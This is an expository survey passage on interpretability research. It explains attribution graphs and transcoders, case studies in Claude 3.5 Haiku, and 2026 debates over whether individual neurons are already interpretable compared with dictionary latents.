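An attribution graph shows which latents influenced other latents and the output on a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues built these graphs for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They extended a method that Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda had developed for per-layer transcoders.

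Researchers first replace every MLP block with the transcoder's latents. They then run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier token) and the factors it uses to rescale the residual stream, and hold both fixed. Finally, they compute the difference between each block's real output and its reconstruction, and add it back as a constant error term. These error terms guarantee that the result matches the original model's output exactly on that prompt, however poor the transcoder is, so the match is not evidence that the latents are right.

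With these parts fixed, the only remaining nonlinear steps are the latents' own thresholds. The influence of a latent *s* on a later latent *t* is then

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where w adds up all the direct routes from *s* to *t*, through the stream and through the fixed attention patterns. The graph has four kinds of node: the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error terms and the possible outputs. A latent's pre-activation is exactly the sum of its incoming influences.

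Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the next step is to find the nodes that matter most. The program takes the absolute value of every influence and rescales each node's inputs to add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these shares, the total influence over paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. A made-up graph with two latents shows how this works.

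| Receiving node | Where its input comes from |
|---|---|
| Output "Austin" | 60% "say Austin" latent, 20% "Texas" latent, 20% errors |
| "Say Austin" latent | 75% "Texas" latent, 25% errors |
| "Texas" latent | 100% the token "Dallas" |

The "say Austin" latent has an influence of 0.6 on the output. The "Texas" latent has an influence of 0.2 directly and 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 through "say Austin", for a total of 0.65, all of which traces back to the token "Dallas". The remaining 0.35 starts in error terms. Ameisen and colleagues call the 0.65 the replacement score. Their completeness score is the average share of each node's input that doesn't come from errors, weighted by the node's influence. Here it is 0.84.

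Pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80 percent of the influence on the output, and then the most important connections between them. This typically leaves one in 10 nodes and one in 500 connections. On one prompt about an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes with a completeness score of 0.70, while a looser setting left 236 nodes with a score of 0.87.

People then interpret and name the remaining latents, and group those that play the same role into "supernodes", a term from Ameisen and colleagues. For example, three latents that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts became one supernode, because only the word's first letter, D, mattered for the acronym. Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic grouping method that worked well enough on all their cases.

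### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million latents. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model correctly answers "Austin". It could work out that the state is Texas and then recall its capital, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

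The graph contained a route through Texas as well as direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin". On the route through Texas, "Dallas" latents activated "Texas" latents, which promoted "Austin" both directly and through latents for saying "Austin". The word "capital" activated latents for saying the name of a capital, which also promoted "Austin".

The researchers fixed their groups and labels before testing them in the original model. They suppressed one group at a time by setting its latents to a negative multiple of their original strengths. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals instead. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model answer with something other than a capital.

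In a further test, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and recorded which latents represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" latents and switched on the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than the suppression tests, because damage to the model could easily make "Austin" less likely but would be unlikely to produce the one answer that the graph predicts. Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, though some needed larger edits.

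The test still uses strengths outside the normal range, which cause the same problems here as in steering. Ameisen and colleagues think they need such large edits because their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. The diagram is also a simplification. One of the "Texas" latents responds to law and government in Texas, which has no obvious bearing on this question. A latent in the late layers makes "Austin" *less* likely where it would be the expected next word.

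Some of the agreement between graphs and interventions is automatic. Suppose that in a graph, latent A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes a word. The effect of A on B is a sum of fixed products, so an intervention that keeps the attention patterns fixed will nearly always reproduce it. Only the effects on C and the word can show that the graph is wrong. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

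### Arithmetic as a check on the labels

Addition is a useful case because people can check a latent's label on every possible input. For the problem 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one route in Claude 3.5 Haiku that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the latents for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as if the model had added 9 + 9. That explanation may be too simple, because suppressing the latents for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would predict.

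The researchers also plotted when each latent is active across all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. This revealed mistakes in labels they had written from ordinary text. For example, they had labelled one latent as representing any sum ending in 5, when it actually represents adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The mistake would have led them to treat an intermediate step in the circuit as a result. Nobody can run such a check for a latent labelled "harmful request", and Ameisen and colleagues expect labels for such latents to be worse.

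### How closely the replacement matches the model

Without error terms, the transcoder's mistakes build up from layer to layer. The largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million latents, and its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50 percent of test prompts. The test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, so the match rate is probably higher on ordinary text, which includes many easy tokens. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5 percent for the 18-layer model and 21.7 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

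Error terms make the output match the original model's, but they leave part of the computation unexplained. They have no inputs, so a path traced back to one ends there. On one example prompt, the graph from the cross-layer transcoder had a replacement score of 0.61, so 39 percent of the influence on the output started in error terms. With per-layer transcoders the score was only 0.37, though the completeness scores were similar (0.80 and 0.78). In another case, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware that a user had disguised with odd spelling and capital letters. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

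Two models can also compute the same output in different ways. To test for this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes inside the original model and inside the replacement with error terms. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the agreement was much worse in later layers.

A narrower test over 20 prompts gave a better result. The influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the second latent of removing the first from the original model. The influence scores predict fairly well which latents affect which others, though the correlation includes some direct effects that interventions confirm automatically.

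### What fixed attention leaves out

Because attention is held fixed, an attribution graph can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why the model moved it. In some cases, that reason is the whole explanation. When a model reads "Aunt" again after a passage about visiting Aunt Sally, it predicts "Sally" because attention finds the earlier "Aunt" and copies the word that followed. The attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku contained only a connection from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction.

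The graph for a multiple-choice question has a more serious gap. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced this answer back to tokens near the letter B but left out how the model recognised 1945 as correct. The researchers searched by hand and found three latents that are active on correct options. Interventions showed that these latents were crucial, but the researchers could only guess at much of the rest of the mechanism.

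Graphs also leave out inactive latents. Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents for being unable to answer a question, and latents for familiar people and facts suppress them. The model answers a question about a famous person partly because the "can't answer" latents are off, but the graph doesn't show them. Researchers who already suspect that such latents exist can find them by comparing a prompt about a real person with one about an invented name.

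Lindsey and colleagues give a rough, subjective estimate that their graphs provided satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful graphs covered only a small part of what the model was doing. They present their published cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, and warn that these cases are biased towards what the tools can detect.

### Improvements in 2026

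Those graphs were built with JumpReLU transcoders, whose penalty controls the number of active latents only indirectly. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead fixes the total number of active latents per token across the whole model. Its encoder pools the latents of all layers and keeps the highest-scoring ones, so layers that are harder to reconstruct can use more of them.

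They tested this on Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, with a budget of 360 latents per token. The middle layers used 12 to 14 latents each and the last layer less than one. The transcoder left 27.1 percent of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, compared with 27.6 percent when every layer got 10 latents and 32.2 percent for JumpReLU, which used 452 latents. In the JumpReLU version, 41 percent of the latents were dead. The new transcoder also produced graphs with higher replacement and completeness scores.

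Most of the gain over JumpReLU came from switching to TopK, and sharing the budget across layers added little on average. With 10 latents each, middle layers 15 to 19 still had more than 40 percent of their variance unexplained, and sharing the budget lowered this by only about 1.5 percentage points. Lindsey and colleagues found that the most abstract latents tend to lie in the middle of their graphs, so reconstruction may be poorest in the layers where these latents appear.

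Other researchers have extended the method to images. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds attribution graphs for a version of Gemma 3 that takes both pictures and text, but the method still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaces all 32 MLP blocks of the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell] with transcoders and leaves out the error terms. The paper reports that the resulting images are qualitatively the same as the originals, though not identical. This is encouraging, but images that look alike to a person can still differ in many details.

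### From one prompt to many

An attribution graph covers a single prompt. The dot products between transcoder latents are fixed across prompts, but many of them are misleading as a description of the whole model. Millions of latents share one stream, so two that are never active together can have a large dot product by accident. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a latent for naming games, many led to latents unrelated to games.

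To filter out these accidents, they multiplied each dot product V by a measure of how often and how strongly the two latents are active together:

adjusted weight = V × (average of a_s a_t) / (average of a_t)

After the correction, many more of the top connections made sense. But the correction also hides real connections. If one latent reliably switches another off, the two are rarely active together, so the adjusted weight between them is close to zero.

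Li and Subramani extracted a circuit for each of many examples of the same task and checked whether the same parts kept appearing. They also asked whether a circuit is specific to its task, since we can learn little about a task from parts that every task needs. They tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including two-digit addition, Boolean logic and school science questions.

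For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every unit with the slope method described above and kept the top 10 percent as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits. Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they removed the task's own circuit and compared the drop in accuracy with the average drop from removing the other five tasks' circuits. They repeated everything with a second scoring method.

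When the units were attention heads (the separate parts of an attention block) and whole MLP blocks, median reuse was 88.6 percent with the first method and 78.4 percent with the second. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, depending on the method. When the units were single MLP neurons, median reuse was only 3.9 or 4.5 percent, but removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by 29.4 or 26.8 points more than removing another task's.

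The high reuse is less impressive in some models because their circuits consist mostly of MLP blocks, which are few. Gemma 2 2B has 234 attention heads and MLP blocks, so each example's circuit has 24 units. Under the first method, nearly all of these units are MLP blocks, and the model has only 26 MLP blocks in total. If each circuit were 24 of the 26 blocks chosen at random, each block would appear in about 92 percent of the circuits, and reuse would be 100 percent. In the Llama and Qwen models, attention heads made up more than half of the typical circuit, so the small number of MLP blocks explains less of their reuse.

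The choice of scoring method also affects which circuit is found. For the same task, the two methods found circuits of heads and blocks with an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical. The first method's circuits for different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

A preliminary experiment in the appendix tested sparse autoencoder latents in only one model, Gemma 2 2B, using a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 latents for each layer. The table gives the results for the first scoring method, with the extra loss as a share of the model's normal accuracy.

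| Unit | Reuse | Extra loss from removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 91 to 100%, depending on the task | −0.2% |
| MLP neurons | 9.4% on average | 29.7% |
| Autoencoder latents | 17.3% on average | 28.3% |

The latents were as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent. Most of the difference in reuse came from addition, where reuse was 41 percent for latents and 4 percent for neurons. The latents gave a shorter description, with about 226 per task compared with 2,242 neurons. In tests on three tasks, dictionaries four times as large did not increase reuse.

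In one task, the model had to complete sentences such as "Bilbo and Frodo spoke in Rivendell before Bilbo gave Sting to". Removing the 256 latents that most examples shared left accuracy at 100 percent, but removing each example's own top latents cut the probability of the correct name by a factor of more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that select the name differ between examples.

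Reuse could be low even if the model solves each example in the same way, because a dictionary can split one function across many latents. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", but found no latent that was active on all of them. The dictionary had split "say 'during'" into many narrower latents, and larger dictionaries split it further. Li and Subramani's measure counts two such latents as different units even if they have the same function. Grouping them into supernodes might reveal a more consistent circuit, but Li and Subramani tested neither groups of latents nor transcoders, so it is unclear whether the groups in an attribution graph recur from prompt to prompt.

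## Comparison with the model's own neurons

Researchers began training dictionaries because neurons seemed impossible to read one at a time. If most neurons are readable, a dictionary for an MLP block may be unnecessary. A model's neurons need no further training, stay the same each time the analysis is repeated, and together give the block's exact output, so there is no reconstruction error. In 2026 several groups argued that neurons are good enough to use directly.

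### Neurons with two sides

Most current language models have more complicated neurons than the ReLU neurons described earlier. In a gated MLP block, each neuron takes two readings of its input x, g = w_gate · x and u = w_up · x. Its activation is

a = σ(g) × u

where σ is a smooth relative of ReLU that is close to g when g is large and close to zero when g is very negative. With one common choice of σ, g = 3 and u = 2 give an activation of 5.7, while g = 3 and u = −2 give −5.7. If g is −3, the activation is only about 0.3 in size either way. A gated neuron can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative. It adds its output direction to the residual stream in the first case and subtracts it in the second. The two sides, or poles, often respond to different text, so recent work counts them as separate units.

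When g is large, the activation is close to gu, which equals (g+u)²/4 − (g−u)²/4. The positive side therefore responds mainly to the direction w_gate + w_up, and the negative side to w_gate − w_up. Each side detects one direction and writes another, like a transcoder latent. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) can therefore compare neurons and latents directly.

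### A grammar circuit made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether circuits need latents at all. They used Llama 3.1 8B and a standard test of subject-verb agreement, in which the model should continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". Harder versions put another noun in between, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of sentences to score the neurons and kept the highest-scoring ones as the circuit. They then set all the other neurons to their average values and measured how well the model still chose the right verb on 40 new pairs:

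faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_model − m_none)

Here m is the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one, and m_none is the value of m when every neuron is at its average. If m is 4 for the full model and 3.8 for the circuit alone, and m_none is 0, faithfulness is 0.95. They also removed only the circuit, which should bring the same ratio down to 0.

About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both measures. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder latents were no smaller at the same faithfulness, and they could also include reconstruction errors, which nobody can interpret.

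Earlier comparisons favoured latents for two reasons. First, many of them treated the MLP block's outputs as its neurons, although the block's final matrix has already mixed the real neurons together. Circuits made from these outputs had to be about 100 times larger than circuits made from the neurons themselves. The second reason was the scoring method, which usually averaged slopes. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap by replacing it with RelP, which holds the attention patterns and other nonlinear factors fixed and needs one backward pass instead of ten.

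Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas-to-Austin experiment, originally done on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. They found small groups of neurons for steps such as getting from a city to its state, and changing these groups changed the model's answer.

These results come from specific tasks with a clear right answer. Two hundred neurons are enough to select between "is" and "are" only because the rest of the model, including all the attention blocks, still runs normally or contributes its average output. A small circuit also isn't necessarily easy to interpret, because each of its neurons could have other functions on other text.

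### Transcoder latents that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski asked what transcoders learn that the neurons do not already provide. They built attribution graphs for the same model from transcoder latents and from neurons, and many nodes in one graph closely matched a node in the other. So they looked for matches between latents and neurons in 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

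A latent counts as matched if its detector row is similar to the direction a single neuron detects and its dictionary direction is similar to the direction the same neuron writes. Both cosine similarities must exceed a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7. Such a match would almost never occur by chance. In Gemma 3 4B, which has 2,560 dimensions and 20,480 neuron sides per layer, the closest of 20,480 random directions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.09. In most of the transcoders, the matched latents also form a visibly separate cluster, so the result does not depend much on the exact threshold.

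The table shows how common matched latents are two thirds of the way through each model, with a threshold of 0.6.

| Language model | Latents in the dictionary | Matched share of the dictionary | Matched share of all activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 262,000 | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 262,000 | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 262,000 | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 262,000 | 37.1% | 82.8% |
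| Qwen 3 1.7B | 164,000 | 4.5% | 47.1% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 164,000 | 11.8% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32,000 | 39.4% | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 131,000 | 16.2% | 59.2% |

Matched latents are a minority of each dictionary but are active, on average, more than ten times as often as the others. The rise within the Gemma family occurs because the larger models have more neurons while the dictionaries stay the same size. In early layers of Gemma 3 4B, matched latents account for almost none of the activity.

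Matched latents also behave like their neurons. The neuron's activation strength predicts whether the latent is active, with a median AUROC of at least 0.977. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the latents are active about a third as often as the neurons, so a matched latent is roughly the neuron with a higher threshold.

Some published findings about latents are also findings about neurons. Other researchers had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. Shabalin and Piotrowski found latents matching these neurons in transcoders for the same layer, and removing those latents' contributions cut accuracy on addition from 94.3 to 30.6 percent. In Gemma 3 4B, they looked for latents that track a character's position within a line, a kind first described in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Seven of the eight clear examples followed the activity of a single neuron.

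### Do the other latents describe the model?

The unmatched latents could be the valuable ones, since they are what the transcoder adds. To test this, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of the MLP block and the transcoder. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes per small change in each input number.

Comparing slopes can reveal errors that don't show up in reconstruction. Suppose a block outputs 2p and ignores q, but p and q are equal throughout the training text. A transcoder that computes 2q reconstructs every output perfectly. But its slopes with respect to p and q are (0, 2), while the block's are (2, 0), so their cosine similarity is 0. A transcoder that computes p + q also reconstructs perfectly, and its slopes, (1, 1), have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the block's.

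In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the block's was about 0.3. The matched latents alone also reached about 0.3, while all the unmatched latents together reached about 0.05. In late layers, keeping only the most active neurons did at least as well as the whole transcoder.

Part of this result follows from the definition. The block's Jacobian is a sum of contributions from its neurons, so a latent with nearly the same weights as a neuron should match the Jacobian better than other latents do. The low figure for the remaining latents is more informative, because a latent that combined a few neurons correctly would also have raised the similarity. Even the full transcoder scored only 0.3. The test covers only tiny changes to the input, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not check whether larger interventions give the same ranking.

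They also trained pairs of TopK transcoders that differed only in their random start. With 32,000 latents, about 9,800 reappeared in the second run, and 7,600 of those matched a neuron. About 94 percent of the latents that matched a neuron reappeared, compared with about 9 percent of the rest. With a million latents, only 22,000 reappeared, about as many as the layer has neuron sides. Slightly under half of these matched a neuron, so the claim that most reproducible latents are neurons does not hold for the largest dictionary.

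The same experiment shows that the headline figures depend heavily on training. In these transcoders, matched latents accounted for only 13 to 25 percent of the activity, compared with 64 percent in the published transcoder for the same layer. The stricter threshold may explain some of the difference, but probably not most of it, because matched latents are supposed to form a distinct cluster.

Many unmatched latents in the TopK transcoders had learned hardly anything. Their detector rows kept a median similarity of 0.48 to their random starting values, while those of matched latents had moved almost completely away. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most working latents, including unmatched ones, had moved away from their starting values.

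Shabalin and Piotrowski started the detector rows at neuron directions instead of random ones. At the end of training, 92 percent of the rows still had a similarity above 0.5 to a neuron, compared with 11 percent after a random start, and training reached the same loss faster. A dictionary made almost entirely of approximate neurons can evidently reach the same loss as one with many other directions, so we can't use the loss to tell which of them describes the model.

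### What transcoders do better

Transcoders reconstruct the block's output more accurately than an equally sparse selection of neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, keeping only the most active neurons gave an error larger than the output's variance, which is worse than always guessing the average. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a single matrix to correct the output of the selected neurons. The corrected output still had a much larger error than a transcoder's, but it changed the model's next-token probabilities less.

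They conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct does not affect the model's behaviour. But the comparison may favour the neurons, because training directly rewarded the correction matrix for matching the model's predictions, while a standard transcoder learns only to match the block's output. A transcoder with a similar correction might also improve.

Some transcoders also outperform neurons in attribution graphs. With 10 to 100 active units per token, graphs built from Gemma Scope transcoders traced more of the influence on the output back to the prompt than graphs built from neurons did. TopK transcoders had no such advantage.

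Latents most clearly outperform neurons at detecting specific word pairs. On 113 standard classification tasks, the best neurons matched or beat the best latents in all eight transcoders tested. The tasks on which latents consistently won involved detecting whether a text contains a particular pair of words, so Shabalin and Piotrowski collected 1,500 more pairs from web text. By the usual score, neurons still did very well, with an average AUROC of 0.988. But the text that most strongly activated each chosen unit contained the right pair for 75.6 percent of the latents and almost none of the neurons.

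The two results are compatible because most text is easy to distinguish from text containing a given concept. A neuron that responds to "New" would separate passages containing "New York" from nearly all others, yet its strongest activation might be on "New Jersey". A high detection score therefore shows that a unit carries information about a concept, but not that it represents that concept specifically. The same caution applies to the 113 tasks on which neurons did well.

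Neurons did better on word pairs in Gemma 4 26B-A4B, where the strongest example contained the right pair 20.1 percent of the time. This mixture-of-experts model divides its MLP blocks into many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. It therefore has many more neurons available for narrow patterns.

Transcoders can also separate meanings that neurons mix. When Gemma 3 4B had to translate the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 were active. The transcoder had latents that combined two to four neurons and responded only to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat this as preliminary evidence that a dictionary can separate meanings that neurons really do mix, but they are unsure how far the original model represents such latents as units.

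### "Already clean"

In October 2026, Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata made the much broader claim, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition and that most neurons group related things together. From a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent.

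The argument starts with the neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who helped make the neuron famous in a 2020 paper he co-wrote on circuits in vision models, now describes it as a detector of V shapes, because a cat's face and a car seen at an angle both come to a point. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its activation the other way. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that pool tables activate it but a dobermann's face does not.

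These further cases support the new description because they go beyond the two it was meant to unite, but they do not make the old description false. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

Cammarata calls his general explanation recursive generalization. During training, a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects, and then things related to those. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic. Another neuron mostly responded to "pr" but also responded to unreadable strings in web addresses, which turned out to be encoded words containing "pr".

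Under superposition, the concepts that share a neuron can be unrelated, so knowing one gives little clue to the others. Recursive generalization differs in that a person who knows one can find the others by looking among related concepts.

The two ideas also have different implications for small models. Under superposition, having too few neurons should produce more arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the smaller ones instead had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car. His versions also included later improvements to the architecture. When size and training data matched the original's, these improvements raised the share of easily readable neurons in the last layer from almost none to at least 99 percent. He thinks the original network's neurons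 were hard to read largely because of its design.

### Testing the descriptions

In a companion paper published on 10 November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how much Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, relies on weak activations. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2 percent of the neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9 percent. They conclude that neurons have most of their influence when they are unusually active, roughly in the top or bottom 3 percent of their range.

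They then sorted each neuron's strong activations by function instead of by topic. For each activation, they traced which earlier neurons had caused it and which later ones used it, and grouped similar patterns into modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or had one mode that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect. Some had several, and Tigges and colleagues accept that these are genuinely polysemantic.

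AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and then wrote a description of it. A judge given only the description could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. The descriptions could also be used to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

In a harder test, a judge used the description to predict how strongly the neuron activates on each token, and the researchers put these predictions into the model in place of the real values. This repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. The result is stronger evidence than a detection score because it shows how well predictions from the description preserve the neuron's effect on the model. But it covers only strong activations, and the 95 percent figure comes from random text, which is as easy to reject here as in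 the naming tests for latents.

### What counts as one meaning

The essay attracted a lot of attention and some strong objections. IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought the essay's definition of a single meaning was too loose, and several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him.

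The looseness matters because people can find a common theme in almost any list. "Pointed things" is a useful description if it predicts which new images will activate the neuron, but a phrase fitted to the examples afterwards may predict nothing. Of the published tests, those by Tigges and colleagues address this best, because their judges had to predict new cases. The 90 percent estimate comes from a separate audit of another model, and Cammarata himself warns that it depends on the thresholds chosen and on what one counts as a single thing.

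The estimate also counts each side, or pole, of a neuron separately. If 90 percent of poles have one main job and the two sides of a neuron are independent, about 81 percent of neurons would have one main job on each side, and most of those would still have two jobs in total. Treating the sides separately is reasonable because they write opposite directions, but a reader who thinks of a neuron as one unit will overestimate how many neurons have a single job.

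For similar reasons, thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the rise from 1.7 percent in 2023 to 90 percent doesn't measure progress. The 2023 figure was the share of GPT-2 neurons that had a good automatically written explanation, while the new one is a judgement about how many jobs each pole has in a much newer model. Hindustan Times reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata went back to the same GPT-2 model and now thinks about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. Both the criterion and the tools still differ from those used in 2023.

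### Weak activations

Descriptions of neurons, like those of latents, fit strong activations best. Cammarata gives the example of a *Titanic* neuron that also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the effect with a sorting test, in which a judge matches passages to the right unit. Neurons did about as well as transcoder latents on the strongest activations, but their scores fell noticeably more than the latents' did on examples from the whole activation range.

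The 2.9 percent figure is meant to show that the model hardly uses weak activations, which would justify setting them aside, but it comes from only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9 percent limit to 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number kept per token rose about twentyfold because the largest model has so many more neurons.

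Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers with 21,504 neurons each, about 1.33 million in total. Keeping 21.5 percent leaves roughly 290,000 neurons for every token. Each might have a clear description, but nobody could read an explanation with 290,000 parts. Verb agreement took only 200 neurons, but those only have to account for one difference between two words, while inneratom-ai required the model to keep nearly all of its ability to predict ordinary text.

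Tigges and colleagues' own figure of 7.8 percent also excludes an expert that runs on every token, which they left untouched. The figure refers to 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for a token.

### Knowing each part and knowing the whole

Nanda's other objection, as Hindustan Times reports it, is that understanding some of what a neuron does cannot guarantee a full picture, because neurons can have a different role in combination. In a deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects might take part in a harmful plan when it is active together with one for socks. Someone could describe both neurons accurately and still not know what later layers do when both are active.

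One way to study combinations of neurons is to look for groups that work together. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), also at Goodfire, searched for such groups in Llama 3.1 8B. For each of 10 million prompts, they found the neurons with the most influence on the next token, then grouped neurons that appeared together unusually often.

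One group of six neurons in six layers makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Without the group, the model continued "Diagnostic services play an" with "crucial" instead of "essential". Keeping these six neurons, along with four that are active on almost everything, and removing all the others in the same layers hardly changed the predictions. Removing only one of the six had almost no effect because the others compensated, so testing neurons one at a time would have missed the mechanism.

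The method found thousands of groups, for functions including addition, closing brackets and copying names from earlier in a text. But groups of up to 128 neurons explained part of the prediction on only 10.3 percent of new prompts. That part can be the contribution of a single layer, and the figure falls to 3.3 percent if the group must account for at least twelve layers. Shilov and colleagues say the remaining prompts may involve computations spread over many neurons, or groups that their search failed to find. The low coverage therefore doesn't refute the essay, but it shows that even good descriptions of neurons are far from explaining a whole model.

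The choice of text also limits neuron descriptions. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) starts from the field's original purpose, which includes anticipating harmful behaviour in situations nobody has tested. A description based on ordinary web text can be accurate for that text but leave out what the neuron does in a rare situation. Switching from latents to neurons doesn't remove this problem.

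### The residual stream has no neurons

Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, that would not make the residual stream readable. Unlike the neurons, the stream has no natural axes, because no nonlinear function acts on its coordinates one at a time. Arora and colleagues found that circuits were about 100 times larger when built from MLP block outputs, which use the stream's coordinates, than when built from neurons.

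We can describe the stream through the neurons that wrote to it, but their names may not explain how a later neuron responds. In Gemma 3 4B, about 348,000 neurons in 34 layers write to a stream with 2,560 dimensions, so their output directions overlap heavily. As in the earlier autoencoder example, a stream of (3, 4) could be 3 × (1, 0) from one neuron plus 4 × (0, 1) from another, or 5 × (0.6, 0.8) from a single neuron. A later neuron that detects (0.6, 0.8) reads 5 in both cases because it responds only to the total. Recording the whole run would show which neurons wrote to the stream, but to explain the later neuron's response, we need to know what the direction (0.6, 0.8) means.

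Attention blocks add to the problem because they have no neurons but also write to the residual stream, often by copying combinations of properties from other tokens.

Superposition may also be more likely in the stream than in the neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that the stream needs compression much more because it must carry everything that later layers will use. She argues that superposition in the neurons as well would create too much interference, and that the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. She also cites a method that splits a model's weights into components, which found fewer working components in the MLP blocks than there are neurons. The argument is theoretical and has limited evidence so far, but it would explain how neurons could be fairly clean while the stream between them is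 not.

The 2026 results therefore challenge transcoders more than they challenge sparse autoencoders on the residual stream. A transcoder describes an MLP block, whose neurons could be used instead. On the residual stream, the alternatives to a sparse autoencoder are other learned directions, such as those of a probe.

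## Comparison with simpler methods on practical tasks

A probe learns one direction from labelled examples, which takes far less compute than training a dictionary. In 2025, several groups compared the two methods on tasks with verifiable answers. If latents capture the variables the model uses, classifiers built from them should do well on these tasks.

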